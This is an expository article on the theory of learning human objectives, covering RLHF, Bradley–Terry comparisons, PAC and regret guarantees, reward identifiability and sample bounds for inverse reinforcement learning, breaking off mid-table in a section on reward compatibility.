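# What Formal Guarantees Prove About Learning Human Objectives, and What They Leave Out

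## What a learning guarantee promises

In reward learning, engineers infer an AI system's objective from what people do or which outcomes they judge to be better, instead of writing it down by hand. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write it down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The objective would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour that nobody wants. Developers of language models now use reward learning routinely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers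 a program can check.

A typical theorem about learning human objectives has this form: if people produce data in a certain way, and the learner sees a certain number of examples, then with high probability it will behave nearly as well as possible, judged by what those people want. This is a guarantee in the mathematical sense, meaning that the conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails for a particular system, the theorem is still true but gives no information about that system.

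The idea of such a guarantee goes back to Valiant (1984), who asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* which classes of rules a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps and with only a small probability of error. Ng and Russell (2000) turned to objectives in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They named as a key issue that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) studied learning from comparisons, with a learner that picks two of K options in each round and observes only which of them won. Their main application was using clicks to choose among ranking methods for a company's internal search engine. Christiano and colleagues then scaled learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning.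 Their contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion.

### Rewards, policies and human data

A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or whole responses, and a higher number means better. In the theory it stands in for a human objective. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. Both belong to a model of sequential choice known as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, the system collects the reward r(s, a), and it moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The episode ends after H steps. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average:

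J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

When H = 1, there is a single choice and no later states depend on it. This case is called a contextual bandit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) first treats a language model this way, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action.

People can supply demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a record of somebody doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses it to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A comparison is a judgement that one clip or response is better than another. Comparisons are easier to supply because the person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. For example, few people could demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

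To learn from comparisons, the theory needs a formula that turns reward into choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.7 gives 0.67, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins in the same way. The function σ is called the link function, and other choices are possible. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal whether the same constant has been added to every reward. It also assumes that people often make mistakes when two options are close in reward and almost never when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters keep making some mistakes even on easy pairs.

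Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model, choosing the parameters that made the contractors' choices most probable under Bradley–Terry. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the language model's score under that reward model, with no further human labels.

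The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If they all share one reward function, err independently, and find every pair equally hard, then each picks the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. But contractors who make no mistakes and want different things could also agree 73% of the time, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

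In the reinforcement learning step the objective includes a cost for moving away from the starting point, the KL penalty:

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from π, r̂ is the reward model, and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model after it was trained to imitate demonstrations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on responses that π₀ rarely gives. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model, which Lambert describes as at best a proxy for the real objective.

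The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r̂/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its results on this bound. The limit is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which is too large to constrain the policy much.

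### PAC guarantees and regret

Write π* for the best policy under the true reward, the one that correctly describes what the person wants, and π̂ for the policy the learner ends up with. The difference J(π*) − J(π̂) is the regret of π̂. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") bounds it after a stated number of samples:

P( J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever the number of samples n ≥ N(ε, δ)

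The tolerance ε covers small imperfections. The probability δ covers bad luck in the sample, which no method can exclude.

Valiant explains the logic with an urn that holds very many marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample that, with 99% confidence, misses only types that together make up less than 1% of the marbles. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with h = 100. For ten types, that is 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions. Types missing from the sample do little harm, because later draws from the same urn will seldom produce them. Reward learning lacks this protection, because a trained policy can make cases that were rare in the data common.

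The second kind of regret applies to a learner that acts while it learns. If it follows policy π_k in round k, its regret over T rounds is

Regret(T) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_T)]

A useful bound on total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the bound is √T, the total loss after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. Such bounds hold either on average or with probability at least 1 − δ.

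*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that both kinds of guarantee leave a good deal open in ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee at level ε may lose ε/2 in every round forever, and many such algorithms do stop learning once they are within ε. A regret bound limits only the total loss, so a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could mean a loss of 0.01 in every round, or a loss of 1 in a hundred rounds and none in the rest. In the paper's medical example, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, because the bound keeps growing with T. A small regret bound is therefore weaker than it sounds for anyone mainly worried about a rare and very large failure.

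### What goes into a guarantee

Every guarantee in this field takes the same four inputs: a model of how people produce the data, a source of data, a class of candidate rewards or policies, and a measure of success. A theorem by Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, has all four in plain view. The person's answers follow a link function that the learner knows, and its slope never falls below some α > 0. The data are comparisons between courses of action that the learner itself has carried out. The true reward belongs to a class that the learner searches, an assumption known as realizability. Success means a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Given all this, the number of questions to people is of order

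d² / (α² g(ε)²)

up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the reward class and g(ε) is the error in the reward that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate. Take away an input and the result can vanish altogether. If the learner does not know the link function, Wang and colleagues prove, the best policy can be impossible to determine even with only two candidates for it.

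The inputs vary a good deal from one theorem to the next.

| Work | Model of the person | Data | Candidates | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Fixed odds for each pair, consistent with one ranking | Pairs that the learner picks each round | K options | Regret over T rounds, in odds of losing to the best option |
| Zhu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | A fixed dataset of comparisons | Rewards linear in d known features | Regret of one final policy |
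| Wang and colleagues | Known link function with slope at least α | Comparisons between the learner's own trajectories | A class that contains the true reward | Final policy within ε of the best |
| Wu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry, or preferences without any reward | Each round, one response from the current policy and one from the reference | A class that contains the truth | Regret over T rounds, with the KL penalty counted in |

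Theorems about demonstrations have the same structure but use a different model of the person. Ng and Russell assume the demonstrator acts optimally. In maximum-entropy IRL, a popular variant, the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with probabilities given by a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

The last column matters when comparing results. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only like log T, whereas the classical lower bound for reinforcement learning is of order √T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues count the KL penalty as part of the value. The best policy under that measure is randomized and keeps its probabilities within a fixed factor of the reference policy's, which makes it an easier target. Their bound also includes a factor of e^(1/β), so it is attractive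 only when the penalty is fairly strong.

Most of these theorems define success relative to a true reward but do not prove that one exists. Wang and colleagues assume an unobservable reward that governs people's answers, and Zhu and colleagues also assume that it is linear. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and evaluated their agents in two ways. When a task had a known reward function, they checked the agent's score against it. When it had none, people judged videos of the agent, and the paper notes that this is the case where the method would be useful in practice.

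Some work measures success by people's preferences rather than in units of reward. Yue and colleagues count how often people would have preferred the best option to the ones the learner chose, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives all its guarantees in terms of preference probabilities. The standard is then what people would pick when asked, so the guarantees don't account for cases where people would pick wrongly.

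### From reward error to regret

A learner that optimises a reward model r̂ does well or badly depending on where r̂ is wrong. Let Ĵ(π) be the value of a policy under the reward model, as J(π) is its value under the true reward. Start from the regret J(π*) − J(π̂), then add and subtract both Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂):

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

This identity follows from algebra and holds for any two policies and any reward model. The first bracket is the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy, π*, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the learner's chosen policy, π̂. When π̂ maximises Ĵ, the middle bracket is at most zero, because π* cannot score higher than π̂ under the reward model. The regret is then at most the sum of the first and last brackets. If the reward model were within ε of the truth for every policy, the regret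 could not exceed 2ε. Zhu and colleagues use the same decomposition to prove their bound on the final policy.

Take one prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward model is nearly right about A and exactly right about B. The learner picks C, which has the highest learned reward. The three brackets are 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, then 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the regret is

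0.05 − 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.7

which matches the direct calculation, 0.8 − 0.1. Nearly all of it comes from the last bracket. That is no accident of the numbers, because the first bracket concerns π*, a policy fixed before any data arrived, while the last concerns a policy that the learner selected for its high learned reward. Selection of this kind favours whatever the reward model overrates. If the data contain C only rarely, an error of 0.8 on it will barely show in the reward model's average accuracy.

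The individual brackets depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to every learned reward lowers the first bracket by 10, raises the last by 10, and leaves the regret at 0.7. Comparisons do not determine the zero point, so a proof has to choose one before it can bound the brackets separately.

The identity also holds when training includes a KL penalty, provided that J and Ĵ both include it, because the penalty then cancels inside the first and last brackets. In the example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with equal probability, so the average true reward is 0.50 and the average learned reward is 0.75. With β = 1, the best penalised policy gives C 38% of the time, and the averages become 0.47 and 0.76. With β = 0.1, it gives C 79% of the time, and they become 0.24 and 0.86. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives C, and they become 0.1 and 0.90. A strong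 penalty prevents most of the loss in this case, but no value of β raises the average true reward above the initial 0.50, because the reward model ranks the worst response first.

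## What behaviour and comparisons can reveal about a reward

Even with unlimited data that people produced exactly as the learner assumes, a learner usually can't determine the reward, because several reward functions predict the same data. More samples help rule out other reward functions but can't distinguish between these. The theory of identifiability describes how the reward functions that fit the data can differ from each other.

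Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If every reward that fits the data has the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy doesn't need to know which reward is true. But the ambiguity may matter a great deal if the developer wants to use the reward in a different setting.

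### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Most of this work replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state s and action a.

Three kinds of change to R never alter how it ranks policies. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, for example, rewards of 1 and 1 can become 3 and −1. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, picks a number Φ(s) for each state and replaces R(s, a, s′) by

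R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains γΦ(s′) when it moves to s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, these cancel, so over a whole trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state.

Suppose a robot can drive straight from Start to End or detour through Stop. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(Start) = 2, Φ(Stop) = 10 and Φ(End) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
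|---|---|---|
| Start to End | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Start to Stop | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Stop to End | 6 | 6 + 0 − 10 = −4 |

Under the original reward, the direct route returns 5 and the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Under the shaped reward, the direct route returns 3 and the detour returns 7 − 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, so the detour is still better by 0.4. The two rewards still differ greatly on single moves, since reaching Stop earns 7 under the shaped reward and nothing under the original.

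### Why no other change works

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The result applies to MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable.

The proof rests on visit counts. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and let r(s, a) be the average of R(s, a, s′) over next states. Then

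J(π) = sum over all s and a of d_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

This formula depends only on the averages r(s, a), so redistribution has no effect. It also makes a policy's value a linear function of its visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid region. If two linear functions rank every point in such a region the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

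We still need to find the changes in reward that add the same constant to the value of every policy. For each state, the visit counts must satisfy one equation, in which departures equal starts plus discounted arrivals. With |S| states and |A| actions, the counts can therefore vary in only |S||A| − |S| independent directions. That leaves |S| independent directions in which the average rewards can change without affecting the ranking of policies. Potential shaping, which has one free number per state, accounts for all of them.

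### What demonstrations reveal

An optimal demonstrator in the robot's task always takes the detour. The learner can infer only that the detour is at least as good as the direct route. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, since it makes every action optimal. If the learner knows that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, it can identify all of them, but it can't tell how much worse each of the others is. For example, with one state and three actions, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 produce the same demonstrations as rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9.

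This is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. But reinforcement learning algorithms often fall short of the optimum, and then the ranking of the other policies matters too. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more, if the learner knows how they make them. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's value relative to the best action in that state, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under either model, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Behaviour also determines the reward's scale, because mistakes become rarer as the differences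 in value between actions grow. The learner can then rank every policy in that environment, by the ranking theorem. With β = 1, the robot's demonstrator takes the detour with probability σ(0.4), or 60%, under both rewards in the table.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for the remaining ambiguity. They assume that the reward depends only on state and action and that the demonstrator's entropy bonus has a known weight λ. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward has v as its value function and the observed policy π as its best policy:

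f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent action probabilities, so 10 numbers remain undetermined. Behaviour reflects a mixture of immediate reward and expected later reward, and an observer cannot separate v from that mixture.

Choosing v = 0 gives f = λ log π, a reward for acting as the demonstrator does. For the robot, this reward is −0.51 for going to Stop, −0.91 for going straight to End, and 0 for the last leg of the detour. It fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about what the detour is good for.

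### What comparisons reveal

When people compare whole trajectories and answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, the long-run frequency of each answer determines the difference between the two returns, so the data fix all returns up to one additive constant. Skalse and colleagues show that the data then determine the reward except for potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state and the rewards of moves that the system can never reach. People comparing the robot's two routes would prefer the detour 60% of the time under either reward in the table.

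Comparisons of fragments can distinguish the two rewards. If people compared the single moves from Start, they would prefer going to Stop with probability σ(0 − 5), or 0.7%, under the original reward, and σ(7 − 3), or 98%, under the shaped one. If people can compare possible fragments of any length, including an empty one worth zero, the data determine the reward of every possible move exactly. This assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward inside it and not by where it seems to lead. Comparing only fragments of equal length does not determine the rewards exactly, because a constant added to every reward cancels out.

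Comparisons would reveal less about the reward if people never made mistakes. Suppose three trajectories have returns 0, m and 1. Faultless comparisons produce the same ranking for every m strictly between 0 and 1, but a policy that always produces the middle trajectory beats a coin flip between the other two only if m is above 0.5. Rankings alone therefore cannot determine the best policy when outcomes are random. Bradley–Terry answers would reveal m, because people confuse close options more often, but this inference depends entirely on the assumed shape of σ. Faultless preferences between gambles over trajectories would also reveal m, and would determine everything about the reward except its scale and shaping.

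People compare a language model's responses to the same prompt, so the constant that comparisons cannot determine may differ from prompt to prompt. This constant never changes which response to a given prompt is best.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Ambiguity that remains among reachable moves | Ranks all policies in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, with every optimal action shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No, except in special cases |
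| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Faultless ranking of whole trajectories | At least scaling and shaping with equal Φ at all starts | Not in general |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starts | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments of any length | None | Yes |

With unlimited data, adding demonstrations to Bradley–Terry comparisons from the same environment provides no more information about the reward, because the comparisons already determine everything the demonstrations would.

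### When the environment changes

Potential shaping depends on the discount factor. If the robot's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the original reward favours the direct route, by 5 to 4.8, but the shaped reward still favours the detour, by 3.8 to 3. A developer who had learned the shaped reward from perfect data would now get the wrong behaviour. With a more extreme potential, such as Φ(Stop) = −100 with the other potentials at zero, lowering the discount factor to just 0.89 makes the two rewards favour different behaviour.

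Redistribution causes similar trouble when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work in the same way. Here are two rewards that nobody could tell apart by watching a demonstrator on this grid:

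| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Once the floor is dry and every move succeeds, reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left. Unseen states did not cause this failure, because every one of these movements occurred in training.

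Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the training behaviour and gives the action that average in the new environment. This is possible because fixing the old and new averages puts two different linear conditions on the rewards for the outcomes, and both can hold at once. For example, if the probabilities of two outcomes shift from 0.5 each to 0.51 and 0.49, rewards of 50 and −50 average 0 before the shift and 1 after it.

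Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that, however small a change in the environment, the rewards that fit the training behaviour can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a scale that tracks worst-case regret. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that a small change would do little harm. The 2024 result covers all possible rewards, and its constructions can require very large ones. If every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, the shift from 0.5 to 0.51 could change an action's average reward by at most 0.02. A learner that favours small or simple rewards may therefore do much better in practice, but proving this would require assuming that the true reward is also small or simple.

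Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories avoid the problem with redistribution. People who compare paths on the slippery grid see which movements happened, so their answers would distinguish reward A from reward B. The comparisons still leave potential shaping undetermined, which is harmless under any transition probabilities but not under a different discount factor. They also don't reveal the rewards for moves that are possible only in the new environment.

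### Conditions for transfer

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity left by the first. Suppose a second demonstrator does the robot's task with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. The detour is now worth 3 and the direct route 5, so this demonstrator takes the detour with probability σ(−2), or 12%. The two demonstrators' frequencies imply value differences of 0.4 and −2. Only the reward x on the last leg of the detour is discounted, so subtracting the second difference from the first gives (0.9 − 0.5)x = 2.4, and x = 6, the true value.

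Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two demonstrators with entropy bonuses. Their environments must be such that

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for all s and a

has no solutions except constant functions w and w̃. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Each side of the equation is a change in reward that one demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal, so a solution is a change that neither can reveal. If only constants remain, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The equation stands for |S||A| linear conditions on 2|S| unknowns, so the condition holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

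A single demonstrator with a deadline can sometimes provide the same information, because behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour identifies a reward that doesn't change over time, again up to an added constant, if the final payoff is known and the actions give enough control over which states the system visits.

Such a condition is of little use with real data if it is only barely satisfied. If the second demonstrator's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the calculation for x would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4, and an error of one percentage point in the 60% frequency would shift x by about 4 instead of 0.1. Cao and colleagues' result also assumes that the reward does not depend on the next state. If it does, each environment reveals at most one average reward per action, and two averages are generally too few to determine the rewards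 of three or more outcomes.

Each further environment adds more equations than unknowns if there are at least two actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies this case of several demonstrators. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies transfer when the demonstrator's objective includes a regularising term, such as the entropy bonus. Without a regularising term, an optimal demonstrator typically uses a single action in each state, and small differences in reward do not change its behaviour.

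Another approach settles the ambiguity by assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy, for example by declaring that some default action always has zero reward. This selects one reward from all those that fit, and the remaining problem is to estimate it and find a good policy for the new environment. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, rather than estimating the reward first and then treating it as known. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer. With limited data, the joint method cancels the leading effect of one kind of error, the amount by which the estimated values fail to satisfy the source environment's equations. Sampling errors from both environments remain, and the source data must cover the situations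 the new policy will encounter. The method's results in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

These results depend on the anchor being correct. If a developer wrongly assumed that the last leg of the robot's detour has zero reward, the 60% frequency would imply that going to Stop is worth 0.4 more than going straight to End at any discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot would then favour the detour, which is 2 worse under the true reward. More demonstrations from the first environment would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

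## Sample bounds for learning rewards from demonstrations

A learner with finitely many demonstrations faces sampling error as well as the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. It can avoid much of this difficulty by learning a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator, which is easier than recovering the reward.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off several aims. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with unknown weights w. Let μ(π) list the expected total of each feature over an episode under policy π, so that J(π) = w · μ(π). If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, then

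|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ max over features i of |μ_i(π_E) − μ_i(π)|

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. A policy that matches every feature total to within ε therefore earns within ε of what the demonstrator earns, whatever the weights are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrator a clear lead. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a small number of rounds. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner. It also notes that Abbeel and Ng stress that this "reward function" need not match the true reward.

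Suppose there are 10 features, each between 0 and 1 at every step, and episodes last 10 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 4,800 demonstrations are enough to estimate all ten feature totals to within 0.25 with probability 95%. A learner that can simulate the environment and picks the policy whose feature totals are closest to those estimates will then earn a reward within 0.5 of the demonstrator's. With 1,000 features it would need about 8,500 demonstrations, and the number of states doesn't affect either figure.

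The guarantee doesn't require a competent demonstrator, but it is weaker when the demonstrator performs poorly. If the driver earns 6 where the best policy would earn 9, the learner is guaranteed only at least 5.5. A learner that knows which features are good can sometimes do better. Suppose all weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the demonstrator averages 5 on safety and 4 on speed, and another policy averages 6 and 5. That policy is better by exactly 1 under any such weights. In general, the learner can look for the policy that maximizes its smallest lead over the demonstrator across all features.

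The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road has an average position of 0, and so does a policy that flips a coin to decide whether to drive along the left verge or the right. If position is the only feature that describes steering, the two match perfectly. Adding squared position would distinguish them, but the designer has to think to include it.

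### Recovering every reward that fits

A developer who wants the reward itself, perhaps for use in another environment, can try to estimate all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward belongs to the set exactly when we can write it as

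r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a) · 1[the demonstrator never takes a in s at step h]

for some function V of state and step, with V_{H+1} = 0, and some non-negative numbers A. The terms in V are the potential shaping of the previous section. The last term makes the actions that the demonstrator avoids worse by any amount, including zero.

The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes the set that they imply. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance: take the reward in either set that is farthest from the other set, and record how far away it is. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. If the true set were all numbers from 0 to 1 and the estimate all numbers from 0 to 0.8, the Hausdorff distance would be 0.2. A small distance means that the learner has neither missed an explanation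 of the behaviour nor admitted one that is far from every true explanation. The PAC guarantee is

P( Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm with this guarantee needs a number of queries of order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. In each query the learner names a state, an action and a step, and sees one sample of what happens next.

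The proof uses environments that are hard to tell apart. In one family, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action, which the demonstrator does not take and which reaches the good state slightly more often. Rewards that fit the demonstrations must make up for this advantage, so the learner has to find that action, possibly at every state and step. The additional factor of S comes from the function V. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward and needs accurate predictions of only one value function. The feasible set allows every V, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution over next states, which takes more samples when there are more states.

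For S = 20, A = 5, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, which satisfy the theorem's conditions, the formula gives about 410 million queries. With the constants from the proof, the lower bound is only about 97,000. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state, action and step equally often is enough. Their upper bound for this method matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it is about 35 billion queries for these numbers. The theory therefore establishes how the required number of queries grows (doubling H multiplies it by eight, for example) much better than it establishes the number for any particular problem.

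These figures apply to a learner that already knows the demonstrator's policy. If it doesn't, it must find out which actions the demonstrator ever takes, because an action taken even once is optimal. The learner needs 299 observations in a state to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that the demonstrator takes there 1% of the time.

The ability to query any state is a strong assumption. A simulator may allow it, but real driving doesn't, and few drivers would demonstrate what they do just before a crash. A learner that can only run whole episodes may never reach some states. Metelli and colleagues note that the guarantee then has to be weaker, with errors averaged over the states that a policy visits. An error in a disastrous state would add little to that average if no policy reached the state more than once in a million episodes.

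### Why simpler rewards can be harder to learn

Researchers often restrict the reward to make it less ambiguous, for instance by letting it depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show that this restriction can remove the guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to the left room with probability 50.1% and otherwise to the right room, over one that leads to each room with probability 50%. A reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right room is consistent with this choice.

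Now suppose the learner estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1%. Among state-only rewards, it will accept only those that make the right room at least as good as the left. The closest of these to the original reward gives 0 to both rooms, an error of 1 in each. If the reward could also depend on the action, the learner could keep the original 1 and −1 and add 0.002 for the demonstrator's action, and the error would be tiny.

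Being 95% sure of getting the direction right in this example takes about 680,000 samples. That number grows without limit as the two probabilities get closer together, so no fixed number of samples works for every environment. The same problem arises when rewards must stay constant over time, or when they must make the demonstrator's actions better by a fixed margin. In the margin case, the estimated set can even be empty.

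### Large state spaces

Ordinary reinforcement learning often handles large state spaces by assuming a linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The number of samples needed then depends on d and not on the number of states S. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, learning the feasible set still requires querying the demonstrator at least about once per state in the worst case.

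Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a short proof that a learner may need to check every state to find which rewards fit a demonstrator's behavior. Take a one-step problem with two actions, where the first action earns the same reward θ in every state and the second earns 0. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the demonstrator takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 fits, because both actions must then be optimal. A learner that has seen the first action in every state but one can't tell which set of rewards is right.

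This argument relies heavily on the demonstrator being exactly optimal. With a million equally likely states and θ = 1, a demonstrator who takes the wrong action in one of them loses only a millionth of a unit of reward. It seems harsh to reject θ = 1 for that. Lazzati and colleagues instead grade each reward by how much the demonstrator would lose if it were the true one:

C(r) = J*(r) − J(π_E; r)

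Here J*(r) is the best value that any policy can achieve under r. The feasible set consists of the rewards with C(r) = 0. Their example is a person who always eats a muffin when offered a muffin, a cake or a bad soup:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | C(r) | True reward lost by optimising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
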